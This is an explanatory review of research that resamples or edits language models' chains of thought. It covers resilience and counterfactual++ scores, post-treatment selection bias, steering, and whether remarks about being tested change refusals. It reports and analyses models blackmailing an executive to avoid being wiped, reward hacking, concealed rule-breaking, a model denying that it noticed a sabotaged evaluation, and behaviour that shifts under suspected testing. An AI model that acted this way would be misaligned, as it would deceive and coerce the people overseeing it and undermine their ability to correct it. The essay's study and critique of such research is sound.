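In the baker example, 50 of the 100 resampled rollouts opened with something other than "I need the total number of rolls first", and 20 of those 50 were correct. Suppose the model soon returned to the idea in 20 of the 50 rollouts, with a line such as "So how many rolls were there altogether?", and that 16 of these were correct. Then only 4 of the 30 rollouts without the idea were correct. Compared with the 80% success rate with the step in place, all 50 rollouts together give the earlier score of 0.382 nats, while the 30 without the idea give 1.03 nats.

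### Removing a step until it stays away

Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the idea again each time it returns. Resilience is the number of removals it takes before the idea stays away. Their algorithm starts with a target sentence, Sᵢ, and a maximum number of rounds, K:

1. Set a counter, k, to zero and make Sᵢ the current sentence.
2. While k is below K, discard the current sentence and everything after it, and have the model write a new ending.
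3. Find the sentence in the new ending that has the highest cosine similarity to Sᵢ.
4. If that similarity is above a threshold, τ, make the matching sentence the current one, add 1 to k and go back to line 2.
5. Otherwise, stop, because the model has abandoned the idea.
6. Return k.

Here is an invented run on "I need the total number of rolls first", with τ set to 0.80.

| Round | New text kept so far | Closest sentence in the new ending | Similarity | k after the round |
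|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "To see what is left, I should first find the total." | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | "The baker sold 40 rolls." | "So how many rolls were there altogether?" | 0.84 | 2 |
| 3 | "The baker sold 40 rolls. Each tray holds 15." | "So 40 rolls is two full trays and 10 more." | 0.58 | 2 |

In round 1, the model opens with "The baker sold 40 rolls" and then returns to the removed idea. The algorithm keeps the opening, cuts at the match and resamples. The same thing happens in round 2. In round 3, the model takes two trays and 10 rolls away from the six trays, calculates 60 − 10 = 50 and never works out the total. The algorithm stops and returns 2.

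Macar and colleagues' written definition of resilience is the number of interventions needed, which is three here, but their algorithm counts how often the idea came back, which is two. The two counts always differ by one unless a run reaches the limit K, so the difference doesn't affect comparisons between sentences.

The algorithm compares every new ending with the original sentence rather than the latest match, so the target can't drift from "find the total number of rolls" to "find the number of trays" over several rounds. One weakness is that it cuts at the closest match instead of the first. If an ending restates the idea twice and the second restatement is closer, the first stays in the text used for the next round. Each run also follows one random path, so a sentence's resilience means little until researchers average it over many runs.

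### Counterfactual++ importance

Macar and colleagues use this analysis to find rollouts in which the idea is really absent. They then compare the answers in those rollouts with the answers when the step is present:

importance++(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

Tⱼ is the sentence at position j of the rollout. The single-removal measure has the same form, but its condition applies only to the sentence at position i.

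The stricter condition leaves fewer rollouts. If an idea returns in 95 of 100, only five remain. Small samples inflate the KL divergence, so an idea can get a higher score just because it is hard to remove.

The condition also leaves the text before position i unchanged. If a model states an idea three times and Macar and colleagues score the third statement, the first two are still in the prefix, although the paper describes the content as absent from the entire trace. The third statement may therefore score close to zero even if the idea had a large effect when it first appeared.

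As with the single-removal measure, a score of zero can also mean that the model found another route, as it did in round 3 of the baker example. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found this kind of rerouting after hand edits. They changed a number in gpt-oss-20b's written additions and let the model finish. In 60 hand-labeled continuations, the model openly corrected the error 73.3% of the time. In another 10%, it built the error into a detour that still gave the right sum, such as 252 + 500 − 325 for 252 + 175. They argue that a step can contribute to the answer in an undisturbed chain and stop contributing once a researcher interferes with it. Counterfactual++ importance is open to the same objection, because it measures how well the model manages when it can't use an idea.

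### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

The main application is the scenario with the executive Kyle, which Macar and colleagues adapted from work that Lynch and colleagues published at Anthropic in 2025. The session begins at 4:53 p.m., and the company's emails show that Kyle will wipe the model at 5 p.m., that only he can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their chains of thought often contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain the threat.

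Macar and colleagues tested whether those statements affect what the model does. They used four open reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Kyle or forming a plan.

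All types of sentence had roughly the same importance under the single-removal measure, so it could not identify which ones led to blackmail. Repeated removal revealed differences. Self-preservation statements were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If the model otherwise blackmails half the time, that corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email that made clear Kyle's affair would be revealed, had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision comes from recognizing the leverage and forming a plan, and that the self-preservation statements work more like rationalizations. Inserting self-preservation statements also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

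The very low scores are well below the roughly 0.01 nats that chance alone tends to produce with 100 rollouts on each side. This suggests that either nearly all rollouts from those points ended the same way or the researchers pooled many rollouts before comparing them. The first explanation is plausible because every trace in the sample already led to blackmail, and a statement about survival may come after the outcome is settled, when no sentence could score highly. Plan-forming sentences in the same traces scored higher, but they were harder to remove, so some of the difference could come from having fewer rollouts to compare.

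Macar and colleagues found no evidence that self-preservation statements have an outsized effect, which they describe as a null finding. They don't regard it as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs in current models, because their black-box method covers what a model writes and does but not its internal activations, and the two may not match. They still find the result suggestive because a model working through a complex scenario often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them.

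Macar and colleagues are less cautious in the abstract of the conference version, where they say the statements are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". That is a reasonable reading of the evidence about the written statements, but it doesn't settle whether the motive matters.

### Selecting on a later event

Counterfactual++ importance uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns after the step is removed. These rollouts may differ from the others in ways that independently affect the outcome.

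Suppose a statement about survival has no effect. With or without it, the model dwells on the shutdown in half of the rollouts and works through the inbox in the other half. The first kind end in blackmail 80% of the time and the second kind 20%, whether or not the model mentions survival. The overall blackmail rate is therefore 50% with or without the statement. But the model is more likely to bring up survival again when it dwells on the shutdown. The table shows 100 invented rollouts sampled after the statement is removed.

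| What the rollout does | Rollouts | Idea returns | Idea never returns | Blackmail among those where it never returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwells on the shutdown | 50 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Works through the inbox | 50 | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 16 |

Among the rollouts that pass the filter, 16 out of 50 (32%) end in blackmail, compared with 50% when the statement is present. This difference gives a score of 0.066 nats, more than 20 times the highest self-preservation score in the experiment, even though the statement has no effect. The filter has mostly removed rollouts that dwell on the shutdown.

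Selection can also hide a real effect, which matters more for a null finding. Suppose that blocking the idea would reduce blackmail from 50% to 40%. Of 100 rollouts, 50 discuss the ethics at length and would end in blackmail 20% of the time with the idea blocked. The other 50 go straight to a plan and would end in blackmail 60% of the time. If the idea returns in 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, discarding those rollouts leaves 10 and 30. Two of the 10 and 18 of the 30 end in blackmail, which is 20 out of 40, or 50%. That matches the rate with the statement present, so the score is zero.

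Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that social scientists often distort their results this way without realizing it, for example by dropping observations based on criteria the experiment may have affected. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* gives a medical example in which an aggressive treatment has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. But among patients who later develop kidney failure, the risk differs by six percentage points between the treated and the untreated, because the treatment affects who develops kidney failure.

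The warning also applies to variables that researchers extract from text. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves that if researchers randomize cases into two groups, then compare cases that share the same value of something measured afterward, such as a feature of a later conversation, they are generally comparing different kinds of cases. Counterfactual++ importance is even less balanced because it filters only the rollouts without the step.

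The comparison is still sound if the treatment doesn't affect the later variable, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, but removing an idea is meant to affect whether it appears. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) shows that some effects can also be estimated when the treatment does affect the later event, if it does so through a mechanism independent of the outcome's other causes. That independence seems unlikely in a chain of thought, where the same reasoning determines both whether the idea returns and what the model decides. The size of the resulting error in the blackmail experiment is unknown.

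Redrawing individual sentences avoids much of this problem. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) checked each new sentence during generation. If it contained the unwanted idea, they rejected it and had the model write another, keeping the rest of the rollout. In the first invented example, this would leave 50 rollouts of each kind and give the correct blackmail rate of 50%. In the second, it would also give the correct rate, 40%.

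The resilience algorithm also keeps the text before each match. The risk of selection therefore depends on which rollouts go into the score. It should be lower for chains that have gone through repeated removal than for ordinary rollouts that happened to pass the filter. Taken literally, the formula describes the ordinary rollouts.

If the model would write the removed idea 95% of the time at some point, redrawing until the idea is absent yields a sentence from the remaining 5%. The model did sample that sentence, but after several such replacements the chain may be one that the model would almost never write.

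### What counts as the same idea

The threshold, again the median cosine similarity, matters more here than in the single-removal measure because the algorithm searches the whole new ending for a match. If an unrelated sentence has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, an ending of 10 sentences has a 40% chance of containing at least one false match, and an ending of 40 sentences has an 87% chance. A sentence near the start of a trace has a longer ending after it, so it can seem more resilient than an identical one near the end.

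Some topics also produce more false matches than others. Many sentences in the blackmail traces mention Kyle, the emails or the wipe, so a removed sentence about Kyle will probably have several near matches in any new ending. A sentence like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" has fewer. Self-preservation statements may therefore have low resilience partly because their wording is unusual.

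Raising the threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more paraphrases. Macar and colleagues give "My primary goal is survival" and "Must prevent wipe at all costs" as examples of self-preservation, but the two share no words. If the model replaces the first with the second, the algorithm may record the idea as abandoned even though the new sentence expresses the same motive. The rollout would then count toward counterfactual++ importance, and its outcome would move the score toward zero.

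Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had a language model decide whether each sentence concerned the topic they wanted to remove, which should catch restatements in different words. The same approach could work for the blackmail traces. The researchers could label every sentence of each new ending and reject any in the self-preservation category, even if it didn't resemble the original statement.

### Motives that stay unwritten

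Even a perfect filter would remove only the written statement of a motive. In the blackmail scenario, the prompt includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails contain the announcement of the wipe. The model processes both whenever it writes a new sentence, so "My primary goal is survival" may add little to what is already in the prefix, and removing it leaves the likely source of the motive in place.

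Plans can also contain the motive of self-preservation. Macar and colleagues quote a plan-forming sentence that describes "threatening to expose his affair unless he cancels the wipe", which is meant to prevent the shutdown. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to label a plan as self-preservation if it emphasized survival, but this example still counted as a plan. Some of the effect that the experiment attributes to planning could therefore be due to self-preservation.

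Singh, Kroiz and colleagues provide evidence that a consideration can have more influence than the sentences that mention it. In their test, DeepSeek-R1 finds a note in which a previous instance of itself explains that it made an evaluation too easy, so that nobody could accurately assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterward whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no 46.9% of the time. In its chain of thought, it often reasoned that it should be consistent with the earlier instance. The rate fell to 33.0% when the researchers rejected and redrew every sentence about the note's author, and to 7.4% when they changed the prompt so that a whistleblowing developer had written the note.

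The written sentences mattered, but changing the author in the prompt had almost three times as large an effect. The most natural explanation is that the model responded to the author's identity even when it couldn't write about it. But the two interventions aren't perfectly matched, because a note from a developer may also be more or less persuasive.

Other reasons for an action can also hide a motive's effect. In another scenario from the same work, Kimi K2.5 edits a funding email for a company whose main client uses its product for surveillance, and often adds a warning for investors. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed the ethical and legal concerns and a misleading description of the client, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. Self-preservation could likewise contribute to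 blackmail but seem unimportant while other sufficient reasons remain, such as protecting the company's existing strategy.

Those other reasons also complicate the case that models blackmail to preserve themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the original blackmail experiments and one other study, and rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. It notes that models sometimes cited their value to the organization, and that the scenario made harmful action the only way to preserve their goals. The models might have been playing a role, following instructions or solving the problem the scenario posed. The weak effect of survival statements fits these explanations, but it would also fit a survival motive that the model doesn't need to write down.

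## Do resampled sentences change behaviour more than inserted ones?

Resampling can add an idea to a chain of thought as well as remove one. Macar and colleagues added sentences to chains from the blackmail scenario and a second scenario about whistleblowing. They compared how much the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing changed when the model sampled the sentences itself and when the sentences came from elsewhere.

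### One meaning, four sources

The added sentences had six kinds of meaning. They suggested an alternative, asked about consequences, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, called for a pause or questioned the current approach. The sentences came from four sources:

- the researchers, who wrote them to discourage blackmail
- other models' chains of thought
- the same model's chains from other runs, where the context was different
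- the model itself, sampling at the insertion point

Only the sentences sampled at the insertion point count as on-policy. The researchers gave the model its chain of thought up to that point and had it write a batch of candidates. They then used sentence embeddings and cosine similarity to keep the candidates with the intended meaning. For example, the model might have just proposed threatening Kyle, and of 100 candidates, 90 start drafting the email, six discuss the deadline and four question whether the threat would work. If the target is doubt, the filter should keep only those four.

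In practice, the filter seems to have been loose. It counted one sampled sentence, "Is there an action required for that?", as a question about consequences, but the sentence followed a remark about a news email, and the model was only asking whether the email needed a reply.

The researchers intervened at the five positions in each chain with the highest counterfactual importance. Sentences from the three off-policy sources changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, usually in the intended direction, and for some targets they reduced the behavior by up to 100%. However, both methods had almost no effect when they targeted statements about self-preservation.

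The 100% figure describes the best cases. The paper plots the changes in outcome but doesn't state their averages, so it gives no number for the typical advantage of a sampled sentence. It also doesn't state how many continuations followed each added sentence. With few continuations, extreme results can occur by chance. For example, if a model blackmails in 20% of rollouts, a set of ten will contain no blackmail 11% of the time.

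In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues attribute the gap to distribution shift. They think off-policy text triggers error correction, and the model ignores or overwrites the sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". Their data fit "not relevant" better, because sentences from the model's other runs were in its own style but had no more effect than handwritten ones. The paper even gives "But I'm not sure" as an example of both a sentence from another model and one from the same model.

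### What happened right after the sentence

The researchers also looked at the 128 characters (roughly 20 words) on either side of each added sentence and sorted the model's reactions into three categories. "No effect" means the model continued as before without responding to the sentence. "Acknowledgment" means it responded to the sentence but kept its plan, and "plan shift" means it substantially changed direction.

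| Source | Blackmail: no effect | Acknowledgment | Plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Acknowledgment | Plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

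In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored sampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones. But most of that difference came from the model acknowledging sampled sentences more often, and the rates of plan shift differed by less than three percentage points. In the whistleblowing scenario, the rates of plan shift differed by about nine points.

These differences are too small to explain the gap in outcomes. The model took up 75.5% of handwritten sentences and 88.6% of sampled ones, and ignored the rest. If every sentence it took up had the same effect on blackmail, the handwritten sentences would have had about 85% of the effect of the sampled ones, but their effect was close to zero.

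The model may have changed its plan after a handwritten sentence and returned to blackmail later, outside the 128 characters. That would be a form of repair and would fit the explanation in the slides. The local scores can't confirm it because they cover only those 128 characters.

Another possibility is that the plans shifted in different directions. In one example, the model was considering Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considered telling others about Kyle's affair so that he would be removed before the wipe. After the sampled sentence "However, that's speculative", it instead considered making a professional argument in an email to the board about the strategic risks of shutting it down. Both count as plan shifts, although only the first uses the affair.

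The categories are also noisy. In another continuation from the same point, "However, that's speculative" had no effect, and the model turned to the next email. The table has no row for chains without an added sentence, and a model working through an inbox often changes direction, so some of the plan shifts would probably have happened anyway.

### Random positions and probable sentences

The choice of positions could have favoured the sampled sentences, because the researchers selected for counterfactual importance and so chose places where sampled alternatives were already known to matter. If they used the same rollouts to select positions and measure effects, chance would exaggerate the advantage further.

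Macar and colleagues therefore repeated the blackmail test at random positions and found a similar pattern. Sampled sentences were still more effective, so the choice of important positions can't be the whole explanation.

In another control, an agent that could see token probabilities wrote the sentences to insert. These sentences also changed the blackmail rate less than sampled ones did. The researchers conclude that "distributional match" matters more than raw token probability.

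That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. If the agent's sentences were about as probable as the sampled ones, they were on-policy too, and distribution shift can't explain why they had weaker effects. If they were much less probable, the control shows little. The paper doesn't report how probable the agent's sentences were.

### The exception in mathematics

On problems from the MATH dataset, the model ignored sampled sentences more often than those from any other source.

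| Source | No effect | Acknowledgment | Plan shift | Average local effect (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% | 3.49 |
| Another model | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% | 3.59 |
| Same model, other context | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% | 3.54 |
| Sampled at that point | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% | 3.84 |

Handwritten sentences also produced the most plan shifts. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than changes of strategy do. For example, "Let me check that" makes sense after almost any calculation, but "Actually, I'm not sure about this" can be confusing after a summary of an email.

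In the last column, by contrast, sampled sentences have the highest score. That score is based on how similar in meaning the text before the added sentence is to the text after it. A chain can change subject without reacting to the added sentence, so the score and the categories can differ. A sampled sentence may also fit the current line of work so well that the model continues as before, which would count as no effect.

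The sampled score has a standard error of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other sources, so the figures for sampled sentences are the least certain in the table. If scores vary equally within each source, there were about a ninth as many sampled sentences as sentences from each other source, perhaps because few candidates passed the filter.

Other work on mathematics shows that very improbable text can change outcomes. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters state their confidence as a percentage after every step. The models' average stated confidence was 95% or higher even at their first wrong step. Theron changed the figures at that step to either 10% or 95% and let the models continue. They corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often after 10% than after 95%.

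These models almost never expressed such low confidence themselves, so the 10% figure was strongly off-policy, yet it affected the result. It could also do harm, as the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 points when Theron inserted it after correct steps. The experiment used only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the outcome was still open when the doubt appeared. It didn't compare inserted doubt with sampled doubt, so it doesn't show which method would have had the larger effect.

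### Specific sentences

Typed and sampled copies of a sentence have the same effect, so the advantage of sampled sentences must come from their content, wording or position. Distribution shift is only one such explanation.

Sampled sentences may simply be more specific than handwritten ones. "However, that's speculative" rejects a particular idea, while a general call for caution doesn't specify what to be cautious about. Going by the order of the paper's examples, the sampled sentence for "pause" was "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess," and the handwritten one was "Wait, let me think about this more carefully." The sampled sentence contains a way to resist the shutdown without blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate would be unsurprising. The handwritten sentence only calls for more thought, which might lead to the same plan.

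Not all sampled sentences are specific. The sampled example of doubt appears to be "Not sure." Without a rating of how specific each sentence was, it's unclear how much specificity explains the difference in effect between sampled and inserted sentences.

The two methods may also have removed different amounts of the original chain. The paper describes the off-policy sentences as insertions but the sampled candidates as "replacements". If insertion kept the original sentence and resampling removed it, the sampled condition both added a sentence and deleted one. At the five most important positions, the deletion alone could have a large effect.

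### Points where the model was already wavering

Resampling can produce a doubt only at points where the model sometimes expresses one, while a handwritten doubt can be inserted anywhere, including places where the model has already committed to blackmail and nothing will change the outcome.

Sampled sentences can look more effective than handwritten ones even when both have the same effect wherever both are possible. Suppose there are ten insertion points. At four of them, the model blackmails in 50% of rollouts, and any expression of doubt reduces this to 10%. At the other six, the model always blackmails, never samples a doubt, and isn't affected by a handwritten one. Handwritten doubts at all ten points reduce blackmail by 16 percentage points on average. Sampled doubts occur only at the first four points, where they reduce it by 40 points, so they look more than twice as effective.

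The test at random positions doesn't rule this out. There too, the model is undecided at some positions and not at others, and the filter finds sampled sentences only where the model produces them.

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that interventions work best before a model commits to an answer. The researchers steered Llama-3.2 3B toward a chosen answer by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations as it wrote. In a problem about the profit on a book, steering toward the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never after that. Across positions, steering success correlated moderately (0.57, on logarithmic scales) with the model's probability of giving that answer without steering.

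That study covered one small model and four problems, and it changed activations instead of text. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, compared both kinds of change in three 32-billion-parameter models. They found a pattern in the activations that distinguished high from low stated confidence. They then chose points where a model had proposed an answer and was about to write a word such as "Wait".

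At these points, pushing the activations toward high confidence lowered the probability of such a word by 48–71% across models, while adding a confidently worded statement of the answer lowered it by only 3–31%. A model's internal confidence can therefore affect what it writes next more than the wording of the latest sentence does. If sampled doubts come mostly from points where confidence is already low, that low confidence may explain some of their apparent effect. But the added sentence was better at making the models finish their reasoning within 128 tokens, so wording also has an effect.

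### Separating the explanations

A fair comparison would test sampled and handwritten sentences at the same points, using only points where the model samples at least one sentence with the intended meaning. It would also remove the same original text and run the same number of continuations in every condition. If sampled sentences then lost their advantage, the original advantage probably came from the choice of points or the unequal removal of text.

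If an advantage remained, the next step would be to vary a sentence's content and its probability separately. For example, the experimenter could reword "However, that's speculative" as "That notion is mere conjecture, however", which has nearly the same meaning but is probably much less likely under the model. People who didn't know the source of each sentence could check that the meanings matched, and the model's token probabilities would show how likely each version was.

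| Content | Probable wording | Improbable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the current plan | The sampled sentence | A close paraphrase of the sampled sentence |
| General | A general doubt that the model sometimes writes there | A general doubt in unfamiliar words |

If distribution shift causes the gap, sentences in the left column should have larger effects than those in the right column, even when their content is the same. If specificity causes it, sentences in the top row should have larger effects than those in the bottom row, and the paraphrase should have about the same effect as the original.

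Both could be true. Wording mattered when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased whole chains of thought, because accuracy fell even though the paraphrases were meant to preserve the content.

The experiment would also need neutral sentences, both sampled and inserted, to show how much any change at that point affects the outcome. Cheng and colleagues inserted a neutral sentence for this reason. Adding a confident statement raised the rate at which their three models finished reasoning within 128 tokens by 15.9%, 27.3% and 44.2% over the baseline. A neutral sentence in the same place raised it by 6.2%, 18.2% and 23.8%, which is between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the increase from the confident statement.

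## Why do other comparisons give different results?

Macar and colleagues found that sampled sentences changed behavior more than inserted ones. Researchers who wanted to steer models rather than measure a step's effect found that inserted text worked better.

### Steering a model while it reasons

The researchers monitored the chain of thought as the model wrote it and intervened in one of three ways:

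- **Replacement:** When a listed phrase appeared, they cut the chain there, added prepared text that pointed toward the behavior they wanted, and let the model continue.
- **Random insertion:** They added the same prepared text at random points, about once every tenth of the chain, without looking for any phrase.
- **Regeneration:** When a listed phrase appeared, they had the model write again from just before it, up to ten times, until the phrase was gone.

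They tried to reduce blackmail by DeepSeek-R1 and to prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is checked. They also tried to stop a Nemotron model from acting on signs that it was being tested. That model had been trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its code when it noticed such signs.

Random insertion usually worked best, and replacement beat it only on reward hacking. Regeneration was ineffective in all five settings tested, including these three, even with more interventions per chain. The pattern was similar when the researchers also added steering instructions to the prompt.

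These results are compatible with those of Macar and colleagues because the two experiments used on-policy text differently. Macar and colleagues sampled many candidate sentences and kept those with a new meaning, such as doubt about the current plan. The steering researchers accepted any text that avoided the listed phrases. For blackmail, the list included words like "leverage" and "pressure", but a model can plan a threat without using those words. For the Nemotron model, the list contained phrases that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait, but" and "However,", so a regenerated passage could still describe the task as a test.

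In an invented example, 90 of 100 continuations from some point lead to blackmail, and 60 of those 90 contain the word "leverage". Only the other ten question the threat, and they avoid the word and end without blackmail. Regenerating until "leverage" is absent leaves 40 possible continuations, 30 of which lead to blackmail, so the rate falls only from 90% to 75%. Keeping only continuations that question the threat reduces the rate to zero. The model sampled the text in both cases, but only the second procedure selects for a different plan.

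The inserted text also differed. Macar and colleagues added one sentence, often a mild one. The steering text stated the direction the researchers wanted, and they could repeat it throughout the chain. Repetition helps if the model tends to return to its earlier plan after an edit. If each insertion has a one-in-five chance of changing the plan for good, a single insertion works in 20% of chains, and at least one of five works in 67%.

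Repetition may also explain why random insertion usually beat replacement, which used the same text. Replacement happened only where a listed phrase appeared, while random insertion used its full allowance in most chains. Random insertion may have worked better because it added more text, rather than because random positions are better.

Steering a model well is also a different aim from measuring what a step did. Suppose a model is solving the baker problem, and an experimenter repeatedly inserts an instruction to answer 12 into its chain of thought. If the model answers 12, this shows that it can follow such instructions, but not whether "6 × 15 = 90" contributed to its usual answer of 50. Resampling that line would provide evidence about its contribution, even if the answer stayed at 50 every time.

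Resampling draws from what the model would otherwise have written, which makes it useful for measurement but can make it a poor steering tool. It can't change the model's behavior much when nearly all the alternatives lead to the same behavior. An inserted instruction can introduce an idea that the model would never have sampled.

### Does a remark about testing change behavior?

Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that a request might be a test, which researchers call verbalized evaluation awareness. If such remarks make models more cautious, safety tests will overstate how cautious the models are in ordinary use. Researchers have studied this question with both sampled and inserted text and reached different conclusions.

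Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, found remarks about testing in about 3–6% of rollouts on safety benchmarks. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found that rollouts with such remarks refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. That gap is only a correlation, because a request that looks like a test may also be one the model would refuse anyway.

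Aranguri and Bloom also ran an experiment on Kimi K2.5. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) describes the method as sampling continuations from just before and just after the remark, the same comparison that Bogdan and colleagues use to score a step. In Kimi K2.5, the remark itself drove the change in refusals.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited the chain of thought and measured covert actions (rule-breaking that a model conceals). Jonnalagadda (2026) writes in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* that reasoning about being tested affected how often models took such actions.

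Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. Jonnalagadda summarizes their design and results. The researchers tested eight open-weight reasoning models on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions, with 500 prompts for each subject. They used prefill to remove remarks about testing or add them partway through the chain. They also compared rollouts in which a model made such a remark unprompted with rollouts in which it did not.

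They measured the change in answers with Cohen's ω:

ω = √( Σₐ (p₁(a) − p₀(a))² / p₀(a) )

Here p₀(a) is the share of answer *a* in the baseline condition, and p₁(a) is its share in the other condition. Adding a remark produced an ω of at most 0.06, and removing one produced an ω of at most 0.12. If a model answers "yes" half the time at baseline, these values correspond to shifts of three and six percentage points.

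Unprompted remarks were associated with a shift of at most 3.7 percentage points, but with an ω of up to 0.31. So small a shift can produce an ω that large only if the affected answer was rare, for example if its share rose from about 1.5% to about 5%. Both methods found shifts that were small in absolute terms, although the comparison of unprompted remarks produced the larger ω.

Even the small effect of unprompted remarks may not be causal. The model wrote all the text in that comparison, but the researchers didn't resample from a shared prefix. Whatever led the model to mention testing could also have affected its answer.

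### Removing and adding the remark in one model

Zhuang and Aranguri tried both methods on Qwen3-32B. They used FORTRESS, a set of adversarial requests about national security and public safety, and selected the prompts that most often made the model mention testing. They distinguished remarks about the model's abilities, such as following instructions, from remarks about its safety behavior, such as refusing.

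The resampling experiment used 44 prompts, with ten continuations drawn from just before each remark and ten from just after it. The table gives refusal rates pooled over all the continuations.

| Kind of remark | Continued from just after the remark | Continued from just before it | Continued from just before it, with no later remark about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About abilities | 45.5% | 45.7% | 32.9% |
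| About safety behavior | 74.6% | 73.5% | 67.2% |

Most of the continuations meant to show what happens without the remark contained one of the same kind, so the near-zero effect in the first two columns may be misleading. When the model continued from just before the remark, it wrote another such remark 66% of the time, and more than half of these came in the next sentence.

The last column keeps only continuations in which the idea never returned, as counterfactual++ importance does. In that comparison, a remark about abilities raised refusals by about 13 points, and a remark about safety behavior raised them by about 7. These figures have the selection problem described earlier, and Zhuang and Aranguri decline to draw a causal conclusion from them.

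In the insertion experiment, the researchers took one chain with no remark about testing for each of 52 prompts. In each chain, they replaced the sentence at a random point with "Wait, the user might be testing me", discarded everything after it and sampled 50 continuations. The model refused in 58.7% of the continuations, compared with 42.3% of the original chains.

The 16-point gap probably overstates the remark's effect. Zhuang and Aranguri chose baseline chains that never mentioned testing. Some new continuations from the same points would have mentioned it without an edit, and the model refuses more often when it does. They also didn't try a neutral insertion, so some of the increase could come from interrupting the chain with "Wait". The baseline has only one chain per prompt, so its standard error is about seven points.

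Their comparison of different wordings avoids these problems because every condition included an inserted remark. The model refused 48.8% of the time with a remark that the user might be testing its ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7% with one about the ability to refuse. So inserted text can have a substantial effect, even at a random point in the chain. However, the second remark comes close to suggesting a refusal.

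With both methods, remarks about safety behavior go with more refusals than remarks about abilities, but the size of the difference varies. Inserted remarks about safety behavior led to a refusal rate nine points higher than inserted remarks about abilities, averaged over all the wordings. When the model wrote the remarks on its own, the gap within the same prompts was 32 points. Inserted sentences may have less effect than sampled ones, as Macar and colleagues found. Alternatively, the model may already be heading toward refusal when it mentions a test of its safety behavior.

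### Remarks and refusals can share a cause

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, offer evidence for the second explanation. They identified neurons (individual units of the network) in QwQ-32B whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned testing and other sentences. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average activity on the other sentences while the model generated new chains. Mentions of testing almost disappeared, and refusals became less common.

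Refusals also fell on a fixed set of questions where the model's chains of thought didn't mention testing either with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 of the neurons steady reduced the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons reduced it only to 54.5%. Removing remarks about testing can't explain this drop, because these chains contained none.

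Feng and colleagues next repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal. They compared the two versions to estimate how much each pathway contributed to the total drop in refusals. Losing the written remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop, and the uncertainty intervals included zero. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, and the rest from other internal changes. The same neurons seem to promote both remarks and refusals, which would produce a correlation between the two even if the remarks had no effect on refusals.

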